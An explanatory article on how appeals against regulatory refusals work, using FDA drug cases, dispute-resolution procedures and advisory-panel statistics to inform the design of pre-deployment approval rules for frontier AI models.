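# Appeals when a regulator refuses to approve an AI system: what drug regulation shows and how to design them

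## What does it mean to appeal a refusal?

An appeal against a refusal asks for a second decision on a product that a public authority has declined to allow onto the market. Such appeals arise under pre-deployment approval, a rule that bars a company from releasing a product until a public authority, or a body it designates, has approved the release. New medicines need this approval in most countries, as do new types of aircraft and some AI systems, such as software that reads medical scans. Officials and researchers have proposed extending the rule to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide what a developer can do after a refusal.

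### One refusal and where it can lead

Lytenava is a form of the drug bevacizumab made for injection into the eye. It treats wet age-related macular degeneration, a retinal disease that is a leading cause of severe sight loss in older people. Its maker, Outlook Therapeutics, first applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval in March 2022. The FDA refused the drug in August 2023, in August 2025 and again at the end of December 2025, according to the timeline in Optometry Times' *FDA approves Outlook Therapeutics' Lytenava for wet AMD* (2026). Each time, it sent a complete response letter, which explains why the FDA will not approve an application in its present form. In the first letter, the FDA cited manufacturing problems as well as thin evidence. By the third, the only remaining issue was confirmatory evidence. The FDA accepted that one well-controlled trial had shown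 the drug to work, as Eyewire reported in *FDA issues another CRL to Outlook Therapeutics*, but it wanted further support and did not specify what kind would be enough.

Outlook had already tried the usual response, fixing what the regulator objected to and resubmitting. After the first refusal, it ran a further trial, NORSE EIGHT, and did not reapply until February 2025. After the second refusal, it added data on how the drug acts and on the natural course of the disease. The regulator sets the terms of a resubmission. Writing to a different applicant in March 2026, the FDA (2026) required an answer to every deficiency on its list, warned that a partial answer would not start a new review, and offered a meeting to discuss next steps.

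In 2026 Outlook instead contested the decision through formal dispute resolution, the FDA procedure by which a company appeals to successive levels of management. The FDA accepted the request in April. In May, according to Outlook Therapeutics (2026), the FDA's Office of New Drugs found that the company had established the drug's effectiveness. The office relied on an earlier trial, NORSE TWO, supported by NORSE EIGHT and the same kinds of background data that had not persuaded the reviewers in December. Two levels of the agency had therefore reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Outlook resubmitted in June, and the FDA approved the drug on July 24, as Outlook Therapeutics (2026) announced.

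That is a better result than most companies get. The process "sees more appeals denied than accepted", according to Citeline's *US FDA Formal Dispute Resolution Guides Evolution Of Trials*.

Another route is a review by outside experts. Replimune, a small biotechnology company, makes Tudriqev, an engineered virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. The FDA refused it twice, the second time in April 2026. The case then went to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses an application and usually votes, without binding the regulator. It voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were evaluable and clinically meaningful, as Carey reported in *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*. The FDA approved the drug on August 6, on condition that a larger trial succeeds. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, credits physicians,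 patients and the agency's advisers with the reversal. The departure of two senior FDA officials between the second refusal and the new application may also have contributed, though BioSpace's *Replimune gives cancer immunotherapy a third try after FDA leadership shakeup* said it was unclear what had made another application possible.

A company can also sue the regulator, though judges mostly ask whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons, and leave the science to the agency. Or the company can give up, since a firm with one main product can run out of money well before it has tried every procedure. Replimune came close to giving up. After the April refusal, BioPharma Dive reported, the company had too little cash to keep developing the drug without an approval, and its chief executive said that it would have to cut jobs.

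### Refusals and restriction orders

A refusal is a decision not to approve a product, which leaves it off the market. A restriction order suspends or limits a product that a company has already released, or was about to release without needing approval. The limits that the US government placed on some frontier models in 2026 were restriction orders, since no US law required those models to have approval before release.

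A refusal and a restriction order can have the same immediate effect, but an appeal starts from a different position in each case. Lytenava stayed off the US market through three refusals and an appeal because a product that needs approval can't be sold until it gets it. A company appealing a restriction order was free to sell before the order was issued.

This changes who suffers from delay. Nearly three years passed between Lytenava's first refusal and its approval. The FDA lost little in that time, but Outlook lost sales. Patients were harmed less than they might have been, because doctors had spent two decades injecting repackaged bevacizumab made for intravenous use. The people waiting for Tudriqev had melanoma that had progressed despite standard immunotherapy, so if the drug works as hoped, the delay harmed some of them far more.

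When a company appeals a restriction order, who is harmed by delay depends on whether the order stays in force during the appeal. If it does, the company loses revenue and its customers lose something they relied on. If it does not, the public remains exposed to whatever risk led the government to act.

The starting position also affects who should bear the burden of proof. Under an approval rule, the legislature has already decided that doubt keeps a product off the market, so the company must remove the doubt. Where no approval rule exists, the government is changing the starting position, so it is natural to expect it to produce the evidence. But a government facing a sudden danger may have to act on incomplete evidence. Its order could take effect at once but lapse unless the government makes its case within a short, fixed period.

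Legislators can change what happens when a regulator fails to decide, without abolishing approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, recounts how the US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. If the agency missed that deadline, the company could sell the drug. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days, introduced trials for effectiveness as well as safety, and made the FDA's explicit approval a condition of sale. Since then, delay by the FDA, which used to help the applicant, has had much the same effect as a refusal.

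### The vocabulary of review

In a merits review, the reviewer asks what the right decision is and may substitute its own. The Office of New Drugs did this for Lytenava when it reweighed the trial evidence and replaced the division's conclusion. In a legality review, a court asks only whether the decision was lawful and reasoned. A judge hearing a complaint from Outlook could have asked whether the FDA had explained why the new data fell short, but would normally have deferred to the FDA on whether the data were sufficient.

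Internal review takes place within the agency that made the decision. Pearce IP's *Outlook Therapeutics Wins Appeal of FDA's CRL for Ophthalmic Bevacizumab* (2026) describes the FDA's version as raising the matter with the supervisor of the employee who made the decision. External review is done by a separate body, such as a court. Internal reviewers usually consider the merits of a decision and courts its legality, but an external body can also review the merits. Australia, for example, has a tribunal outside its medicines regulator that can decide the merits for itself.

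Internal reviewers know the subject, but they may be reluctant to find against their colleagues. Bringing in new reviewers can cause problems too. For Replimune's first resubmission, the FDA appointed a new team to "maintain objectivity and account for potential bias", according to pharmaphorum's *FDA hands another rejection to Replimune's melanoma therapy*. Replimune complained that the earlier team had thought its evidence adequate and that the agency had been inconsistent. Applicants have some reason to be dismayed by such a change when they have spent months learning what the first team wanted.

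The standard of review is how wrong a decision must look before the reviewer will overturn it. Under a deferential standard, a court upholds a refusal if a reasonable regulator could have made it, even if the judges would have approved the product. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, Outlook had to show that Lytenava works, so the FDA could refuse it without showing that it doesn't.

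People often confuse the burden of proof, which concerns the product, with the standard of review, which concerns the earlier decision about the product. A company that faces both a burden of proof and a deferential court has to persuade the court that no reasonable regulator could have doubted its evidence. That is much harder than persuading a fresh reader that the evidence is good.

A remand sends a decision back to whoever made it. If a court found that the FDA had ignored a relevant trial, it would typically order the agency to reconsider the application taking that trial into account, and the agency could then lawfully refuse again for better reasons. Outlook won its internal appeal, but that did not put its drug on the market either. The Office of New Drugs settled the question of effectiveness and directed the division to agree the drug's labelling with the company, which still had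 to resubmit and wait up to 60 days for a decision.

A stay suspends the effect of a decision during an appeal. With a stay, a developer ordered to withdraw an AI model could keep offering it until the court ruled. A stay does almost nothing for a company whose product has never been approved, because the product remains unapproved even while the refusal is suspended. That company would need provisional permission to sell, and a reviewer who granted it would be allowing the sale of a product that the regulator had just judged unready.

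### Two kinds of error

A regulator makes a wrongful refusal when it rejects a product that is safe and effective enough to approve, and a wrongful approval when it approves one it should have refused. No regulator working from incomplete evidence can avoid both errors entirely. Asking for more evidence generally reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals, or at least makes them last longer.

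Disasters from unsafe drugs shaped the modern FDA. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, which killed more than 100 people, and Congress passed the 1938 law in response. A generation later Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application for thalidomide, a drug that turned out to cause birth defects. If the manufacturer had been able to appeal to a more sympathetic reviewer and had won, the result would have been a wrongful approval that harmed many children.

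Appeal rights do more to correct wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. A refused company knows that it has lost, has the file and has a financial reason to fight. Patients who would have benefited from the product are harder to identify, but the company's interest roughly matches theirs, so its appeal may help them too. The people whom a wrongful approval will hurt usually do not know at the time that they will be harmed. They took no part in the proceedings, and in many systems they have no right to challenge the result. Once the harm is clear, they may be able to sue for damages, but that is not an appeal against the approval. An appeal system that only applicants can use will therefore correct some wrongful refusals and occasionally create a wrongful approval, but it cannot correct an approval that was wrong from the start. Economists have modelled the separate question of whether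 the prospect of such appeals also makes a regulator less strict in its first decisions.

It is also hard to tell afterwards which error, if any, occurred. The European Commission and the UK regulator had both authorised Lytenava by July 2024. This lends some support to the view that the later US refusals were wrongful, though regulators may reasonably ask for different amounts of evidence. The case of Tudriqev is even less clear, because its approval rests on a trial with no comparison group. Gardner reports that the larger trial should produce results in late 2027. Until then, nobody can say with confidence whether the FDA was wrong to refuse the drug twice or to approve it.

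### Why the comparison is usually with drugs

Drug regulation is the best-known system in which a government requires experiments before sale and can refuse approval after seeing the results. Carpenter (2024) calls the general type "approval regulation", which requires a minimum of experimentation and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, made the comparison to AI in May 2026, when he said that future models should reach the public only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). In October Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, called for an approval system modelled on the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

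US policy has not followed. President Trump postponed signing an AI order later that May because he disliked "certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he eventually signed set up a voluntary framework for early government access to models, and it says it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Proposals for a binding rule continue. On December 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a draft law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers.

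Other industries also offer models for regulating AI. *Certified Safe* takes most of its design from aircraft certification. A July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. But for appeals, drug regulation has the advantage of a long record of contested refusals, many of them public.

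The comparison has limits because a drug is a fixed product that a company can test in trials on a defined group of patients, while AI developers keep changing their models and other people copy and adapt them. Carpenter doubts that a regulator could easily define an AI product or estimate how likely it is to cause harm. Lytenava was the same drug in July 2026 as at its third refusal seven months earlier, but an AI developer that waited that long for a ruling might well have replaced the disputed model.

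## What can a drug company do when the FDA refuses its application?

A company whose application the FDA has refused has two main options within the agency. It can accept the objections and apply again with better evidence, or it can appeal to more senior officials, arguing that the evidence already on file was good enough. Outlook Therapeutics did both with Lytenava. The FDA strictly requires new evidence to go in a new submission, so an appeal can rely only on what the agency has already seen.

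### The refusal letter and the meeting after it

A complete response letter may list faults that an inspector found in the factory, which the company must correct. It may also list deficiencies in the clinical evidence, which can cost far more to fix. Torrente and Kaur (2018), in *Formal Dispute Resolution*, draw on their work as lawyers for drug companies. In two of the cases they describe, the FDA wanted at least one more large trial before it would approve the drug.

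The company usually meets the reviewers next and can use the meeting to find out what would satisfy them. Under the FDA's guidance on appeals, *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), a company that wants to appeal should first ask the original decision-maker to reconsider. More senior officials do not intend to accept an appeal until the reviewers have replied that their decision stands. The company may not include new data, or a new analysis of old data, in the request.

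A company that thinks the reviewers have misunderstood it can also go to the drug centre's ombudsman, who works informally and in confidence. *Industry Conflicts With FDA* (Brennan, 2015) reports that Virginia Behr, then the ombudsman, handled 322 communications in 2014, mostly with industry, and described many of the conflicts as "just misunderstandings". The ombudsman can't overturn a decision, and the FDA asks companies not to use the ombudsman and the appeal procedure at the same time.

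### Applying again

A resubmission can contain anything that answers the letter, such as a new trial, a reanalysis or proof that the company has repaired the factory. The FDA negotiates its review deadlines with industry every five years, when Congress renews the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), the law that lets the agency charge companies for reviews. Under the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the agency aims to decide 90% of minor resubmissions within two months and 90% of larger ones within six. A standard application for a new drug takes about a year. Preparing a resubmission often takes longer than the FDA's review of it, particularly for a company like Outlook that has to run another trial.

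Resubmission accounts for far more approvals than appeals do. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters that it had sent between 2020 and 2024, all for products it later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The FDA's drug centre granted only 23 appeals from 2003 to 2014. The periods differ, and some of the companies that received the 200 letters may have appealed before winning approval, but the difference is too large for appeals to be the usual route to approval after a refusal.

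The 200 letters don't show how likely a refused company is to win approval eventually, because the FDA chose them from drugs it had since approved, and one drug can have several letters. Calculating that chance would require following every drug first refused in a given year until the FDA approved it or the company gave up.

The two routes also overlap, because a company that wins an appeal may still have to resubmit, as Outlook did. The appeal changes what the resubmission has to contain, which can matter a great deal to a company that can't afford another trial.

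### Taking the dispute up the chain

In 1997 Congress told the FDA to make sure it had adequate procedures for reviewing scientific disputes with companies. The agency already had one regulation on internal appeals in general (21 CFR 10.75) and another on disputes over new drug applications (21 CFR 314.103), according to its *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*. It now handles appeals under both through a process called formal dispute resolution. Most of the rules for this process are in guidance, which does not bind the agency or companies and creates no rights. But FDA staff may depart from the guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement.

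The company files its appeal as an amendment to the application. It describes the disagreement, says what it has already tried and proposes a solution. It must also list the documents it relies on and confirm that none of them is new. A project manager checks the paperwork and passes it to the official who will decide the appeal, usually the director or deputy director of the unit above the one that made the original decision.

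In the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which reviews most medicines for the FDA, the levels run from the review division to an office, then to the Office of New Drugs, then to the head of the centre. An appeal starts one level above whoever signed the refusal. If a division signed it, the company may need two rounds to reach the Office of New Drugs. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the office above the division signs, so the first appeal goes straight to the Office of New Drugs. Torrente and Kaur plan for a possible second round, and they warned one client from the start that its dispute would probably need both.

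After appealing to the head of the centre, the company can ask the FDA commissioner to review the case. Under the guidance the commissioner may decline, and the user-fee agreement sets no deadline for a reply. The company therefore has less than the right of appeal that Golden describes in *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration*.

The FDA says it will accept appeals from anyone other than the applicant only in unusual circumstances, because outsiders are very unlikely to have the information they would need. That is hard to dispute in practice, since drug applications are confidential, but it means that a patient group that objects to a refusal usually has to rely on the company to appeal.

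The company also needs a formal decision to appeal against, such as a refusal or an order that stops a clinical trial. Reviewers' advice in meeting minutes or letters does not count, although the FDA used to accept appeals against it. When the agency proposed to stop accepting them in 2015, Torrente and Yeshua (2015) objected in *HP&M Asks FDA Not to Narrowly Constrict the Formal Dispute Resolution Process* that these disputes involve critical questions in a drug's development. The agency kept the restriction in its 2017 guidance, reasoning that companies are free to ignore advice.

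That is true, but a company that ignores advice about its main trial is taking a very expensive risk. If reviewers say that one trial will not be enough, the company can run a second trial it thinks unnecessary, or apply with one, wait for the refusal and then appeal. It can also ask for a meeting attended by the next level of management, though the senior official typically doesn't decide anything there. Golden adds that the 1997 law refers to a "scientific controversy" and does not exclude controversies that arise from advice.

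### Why an appeal can't contain new evidence

The official who hears an appeal may consider only the file that the original official had. The FDA excludes even a new statistical analysis of old data, because the original official might have decided differently after seeing it.

There is a good case for the rule. Without it, a company could save its best analysis for a senior official and bypass the specialists who know the application. The rule also limits the appeal to whether the first decision was right on the evidence available. But companies with a real improvement to offer must go back to the same reviewers and wait for another decision. Golden says this arguably creates inefficiencies.

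Under this rule, the Office of New Drugs could weigh Outlook's extra background data because the company had added them to the file in a resubmission before it appealed. If Outlook had appealed after the second refusal and tried to introduce the data in that appeal, the FDA would probably have turned it away.

The official hearing an appeal can introduce a new analysis, which the company cannot do in its own appeal. In one of Torrente and Kaur's cases, the dispute was about how to handle missing data. The Office of New Drugs disagreed with both sides and suggested a third statistical method. That method produced a statistically significant result, and the FDA approved the drug without another study.

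The FDA will not hear an appeal while the company pursues the same dispute elsewhere. In 2017, it declined to accept an appeal from Amgen while Amgen was suing over the same issue. A company can ask for an advisory committee as part of its appeal, but the FDA decides whether to call one.

### What the 30-day goal means

The FDA aims to respond to an appeal within 30 days, and under the agreement that Brennan described in 2015 it had to do so for 90% of requests. The official may respond with a decision, or may first ask for clarification, call a meeting or consult experts, in which case a new 30-day period starts when that step is complete. If the company asks for a meeting, the 30 days also run from the date of that meeting.

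The best-known figures on how this works come from a 2016 analysis by Khushboo Sharma, who managed the procedure at the drug centre, and colleagues. They looked at appeals to the centre from 2003 to 2014. As Golden reports, officials gave an interim response in 41 of the 140 appeals that they accepted and reviewed. In about half of those responses they asked for a meeting, and in most of the rest they wanted more information. The time a dispute took depended heavily on how many levels of management reviewed it:

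| Levels of review | Share of disputes | Median response time | Mean response time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 79% | 30 days | 57 days |
| Two | 16% | 211 days | 249 days |
| Three | 5% | 256 days | 265 days |

A few unusual cases, such as appeals that companies later withdrew, may distort the averages, but the increase at the second level is still large. An appeal that ends at the first level is much faster than running a trial, but one that goes further can take most of a year, and the company may then have to resubmit its application.

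### How often companies win

Of the 140 appeals in the analysis, the FDA granted 23 (16%) and denied the rest. The analysis included only appeals that passed the centre's paperwork check. Since 81% of the appeals it received passed, roughly one in eight of all appeals succeeded outright.

Many of the others failed for avoidable reasons. Of the appeals that the centre declined to accept, 44% contained new information, 28% came from companies that had not first asked the division to reconsider, and 16% concerned a decision by a different FDA centre. In the rest, another proceeding was under way or a lower-level appeal had not finished.

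Companies appealed the result of an earlier appeal to a higher level 29 times, and the centre completely overturned the lower decision only once.

Companies' odds of winning an appeal also seem to have worsened over the period. According to Brennan, Sharma told an industry conference in 2015 that the FDA had granted five appeals and denied 55 between fiscal years 2011 and 2014. That is a success rate of about 8%. If Sharma counted the same way both times, the FDA had granted 18 of the 80 earlier appeals, or about 22%. Officials may have become less willing to overrule their staff. But companies were also filing more appeals, including 29 in fiscal year 2014, and the additional ones may have been weaker.

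The 16% figure covers appeals against several kinds of decision, such as orders stopping trials, so it is not the success rate for refused applications alone. A low rate could mean that the FDA's first decisions are sound, or that supervisors defer too readily to their staff. The figures are old, and Citeline's more recent observation about the odds does not include a count.

### What a denial can include

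An official who denies an appeal should give reasons, and may suggest another way to settle the dispute or say what the company could do to meet the remaining concerns. Torrente and Kaur argue that these suggestions are often what the company needed, and that the FDA's figures therefore make appeals look much less useful than they are.

One of Torrente and Kaur's clients had received a second refusal for a drug for a life-threatening condition, and the reviewers wanted at least one more trial. The Office of New Drugs formally denied the company's appeal but, instead of requiring the trial, proposed that an advisory committee review the existing data. The committee voted in favour, and the FDA approved the drug with no further late-stage trial data. Torrente and Kaur count this case as one win, whereas the FDA would count it as two denials because the company went through two levels of appeal.

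They also report that from 2015 to 2018 they helped with at least nine products that completed the procedure. They estimate that the FDA would record twelve appeals, of which it granted three and denied nine, a success rate of 25%. They count seven of the nine products as successes, or 78%, because those products came out with a better path to approval.

That difference has two causes. Counting products instead of appeals raises the share of outright wins from 25% to at most 33%, if the three granted appeals were all for different products. The rest of the increase comes from counting some denials as wins. Since only three appeals were granted, at least four of the seven winning products must have ended with a denial that left the company better off.

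This is believable, but one law firm's experience with nine products is a poor guide to appeals in general. The firm sells help with appeals, and its lawyers decided what counted as a win. They also say they advise clients against appealing when the likely gain is too small or too remote, so their cases should do better than average. A better path also doesn't guarantee approval. In the case above, the advisory committee could have voted the other way.

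The strongest support comes from the FDA's side. Sharma, who had no fees at stake, told the 2015 conference that denial letters often offer an alternative path, and that an alternative or a compromise usually makes a further appeal unnecessary. This may also help explain why 79% of disputes stopped after one level, though some companies surely stopped because they had run out of money or no longer expected to win.

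So an appeal probably helps more than 16% of the time but less than 78%. Golden notes that the FDA's figures have no category for a partial win. The agency could narrow the range by recording whether each denial removed or reduced a requirement in the original letter.

### Publishing the letters

Until 2025 the public usually learned why the FDA had refused a drug only if the agency later approved it or the company chose to explain. Most of the refusal letters that the FDA released in July 2025 were already public in the files of approved drugs. The agency made a larger change that September, when it announced that it would publish new letters promptly after sending them and released 89 more for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn.

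Lawyers soon questioned whether the FDA could publish its rejection letters. Jungman (2025) pointed out in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* that one of the agency's own regulations, 21 CFR 314.430, prohibits it from disclosing an application's existence before approval. An unnamed company then filed a petition complaining that the FDA gave companies too little say in what it released and had left confidential details in earlier letters. Publication has been on hold since April 2026, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026).

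In July the administration said it would propose a rule to give the disclosure of complete response letters (CRLs) a legal basis. *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (BioCentury, 2026) gave October as the expected date. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the FDA appeared to have paused the disclosures.

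Investors and analysts mostly liked the policy, arguing that it made the FDA more accountable and taught smaller companies what reviewers look for (Pharmaceutical Executive, *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL's Following Citizen's Petition*, 2026). A company considering an appeal could also use the letters to check whether reviewers had accepted similar evidence for another drug. But a small company may not want its investors to read a refusal that it is still trying to overturn.

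### The next user-fee agreement

The written appeal procedure has changed little. The current edition of the guidance dates from May 2019, and the FDA still listed it as final in May 2026. The agency finalised separate guidance on disputes in December 2025, but that covers orders about over-the-counter drugs (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA clarifies process for disputing OTC orders in final guidance*).

The next user-fee agreement would run for five years from October 2027. Minutes from the FDA (2026) show that industry representatives accepted the agency's revisions to the section on major disputes at a negotiating meeting in March 2026, but they do not describe the revisions. The changes were probably modest, since the detailed summaries in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) and Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) list no change to appeals. The FDA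 must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027, and Congress must pass a new law before the current one expires that September.

The proposal does much more to prevent refusals than to help companies contest them. When a factory inspection finds faults that could lead to a refusal, the FDA would warn the company, which could then ask for a meeting before the decision. The agency could extend its deadline once, by three months, to leave time for this. If it still refused the drug because of the factory, the company could request another meeting about what to correct. A company with a sound drug but a faulty production line would be far better off with three more months of review than with a refusal and a resubmission.

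The FDA would also pay an outside contractor to study first-round reviews, including when and why they end in refusal, and to recommend ways to avoid unnecessary refusals. The study would cover applications under both the current agreement and the next. An interim report would be due by the end of March 2030, and the final report two years later.

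## What do advisory panels add to a disputed decision?

In an internal appeal, FDA managers judge the work of their own staff. An advisory committee brings in outsiders, and the FDA usually follows their vote. A panel can therefore help a refused product win approval or make approval much less likely.

### Who sits on a panel

The FDA has about 30 committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, examines the two that review opioids. Each has 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers, and may have a non-voting member from industry. Standing members serve for up to four years. The FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting, and it invited an average of 29 people to each of the 17 opioid meetings GAO studied, more than the core members of both committees combined. Because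 the agency picks temporary members after it knows which product will be discussed, it has some influence over the result.

Panel members must disclose investments, grants, consulting work and other ties to the topic. If the FDA finds a financial conflict, it can exclude the member or grant a waiver. To grant a waiver, it must find that the interest is too small to affect the member's advice, or that the panel's need for the member outweighs the conflict. The FDA must publish the size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

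GAO counted 15 recusals and one waiver among 496 invitations to the opioid meetings. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The cancer drug committee received 24 waivers over a similar period, the most of any drug committee.

It is harder to check whether the FDA applies its conflict-of-interest rules consistently. In 2019 the agency withdrew its published method for deciding what counts as a financial conflict. A 2012 law requires guidance on the subject, but the FDA had not issued a replacement by March 2026. The agency also lets some panel members take part when their relationships only give the appearance of bias. It does not publish those decisions, so a company that loses a vote may never learn that a panellist had such a relationship.

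### The hearing and the question

A panel meeting can last from five hours to 18 hours over several days, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It includes an open hearing where anyone with relevant information or views can speak. Patients can tell the panel what a modest benefit would mean to them, which a trial may measure badly. But companies sometimes recruit these speakers and pay for their travel. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose such support but can't require them to, as it does panel members. At the opioid meetings, speakers made a disclosure in 109 of 137 presentations, and in most of those 109 they reported no financial interest.

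The FDA also writes the questions, and the wording can affect the vote. In July 2026, two panels met on consecutive days to consider products the agency had already refused: Replimune's melanoma treatment and deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease caused by the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Replimune's panel voted 10 to 3 that its trial results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". Capricor's panel voted 9 to 3 that its results did not amount to "substantial evidence" of effectiveness (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

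Substantial evidence is the legal standard for approving a drug. A panellist could find a result clinically meaningful and still doubt that it met that standard, so the two votes are not directly comparable. Replimune might also have won a vote on Capricor's question, but probably by a smaller margin.

A committee's advice does not bind the agency, for good reasons. Panellists spend a day or two on an application that reviewers have studied for months, and they don't have to defend the decision afterwards.

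### Panels before a decision and panels on appeal

The FDA usually calls a panel while it is still reviewing an application. The review division generally decides whether to call one, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. If the agency approves a new drug without consulting a panel, it must explain in writing why it didn't consult one, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*.

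A company can also request a panel at any point in a formal appeal. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, the agency should grant the request if a panel is appropriate and would be helpful at that stage. The guidance gives no more specific test, so the company has little basis for insisting. If the FDA agrees, the dispute goes to the next suitable meeting with room on its agenda. If it declines, it should explain why and describe anything the company can do about its concerns. The official deciding the appeal may also consult individual committee members without calling a meeting, which is likely to be faster but gives the company no public hearing.

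The two July panels took place while the FDA was reviewing resubmissions, not during a first review or a formal appeal. This is the better time to hold a panel if a refused company has new evidence to present.

An advisory panel is also a risk for the company. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*, reported that the panel had rejected FDA scientists' arguments that the company hadn't clearly shown the treatment to work. The agency approved the drug a week later. Capricor's panel, however, shared the reviewers' doubts and voted 9–3 against the company, and the FDA refused deramiocel for a second time in November. Capricor's shares fell 74% before the market opened, according to Griffith (2026), in *Capricor Shares Sink 74% After FDA Rejects Duchenne Cell Therapy*. The public vote will also make it harder for Capricor to argue that the reviewers were unreasonable.

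### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare with its actions.

Earlier studies found somewhat less agreement. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time. Another study found 28% disagreement in new drug decisions from 1997 to 2006. These figures don't establish a trend, because the studies covered different decisions and followed them for different lengths of time.

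The studies also seem to contradict each other on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its panels. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, it was stricter in 62 cases, or about three quarters of the disagreements. Daval and colleagues concluded that it was more likely to be lenient. Much of the difference comes from when the researchers checked. Zhang's group looked one year after each vote, while Daval's group looked both then and in November 2022:

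| Panel's vote on a new drug | Approved within one year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The later column leaves out eight votes that a second panel vote replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its panels supported and approved eight that they opposed. By November 2022, the counts were five held back and 20 approved. So the agency was stricter than its panels at first and more lenient in the long run. It looked stricter early on partly because panels voted yes more than twice as often as no. At one year, the FDA had departed from similar shares of the favourable votes (15%) and the unfavourable ones (12%).

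The FDA did not overrule its advisers in every later approval. Approvals that followed a negative vote typically came almost two years after it, compared with 74 days after a positive vote, and by then the company may have had better evidence. For six drugs, a second panel reversed the first panel's negative vote, and the FDA approved all six. It approved the 20 drugs in the table without asking for another vote, so nobody knows whether the panels would have changed their minds.

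For a refused company, the most useful figure is that 97% of drugs with a favourable vote eventually reached the market, though 15% took more than a year or never did. But most of these votes came before the FDA had made any decision. An agency that has already refused a product in writing may be harder to persuade.

High agreement also doesn't prove that panels change decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may organise a meeting to favour the result it wants. A better test would compare the reviewers' position before each meeting with the final decision. In Replimune's case, the reviewers were still arguing against the drug at the meeting, and the final decision went against them. But the agency's leadership had also changed, so the outcome can't be attributed to the panel alone.

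### Aducanumab

The best-known case of approval against a panel's advice is aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm for early Alzheimer's disease. Biogen's two large trials had conflicting results, and in November 2020 the panel considered whether the successful one was good enough evidence that the drug slowed patients' decline. Ten of its 11 members voted against the drug, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*, and none voted for it.

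The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 despite its advisory panel's opposition. It granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The panel had not voted on that argument. A regulator can therefore avoid contradicting its advisers' votes by basing its decision on a question they did not vote on.

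Several panel members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, told the *New York Times* that it "might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory. Kesselheim later co-wrote the 2023 voting study with Daval, and this experience may have influenced the study's call for the FDA to define the role of panels more clearly. The study's vote counts, however, come from public records.

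Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and few people received it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the trial never showed whether the panel had been right. The panel's vote did not prevent the approval, and its members had no way to appeal. But because they had voted in public, insurers and doctors knew how little support the evidence had among the FDA's own advisers.

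In 2016, before the aducanumab decision, the FDA had also approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against its panel's advice.

### The case for and against panels

The main argument for panels is that they make both sides explain themselves in public to people who don't work for either. The law requires open meetings, and the meeting documents can include trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. This openness is especially valuable after a refusal, now that the FDA has paused publication of its refusal letters. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* defends the vote as a measure of the panel's collective view. Without a vote, the company and the reviewers could each quote the panellists who agreed with them.

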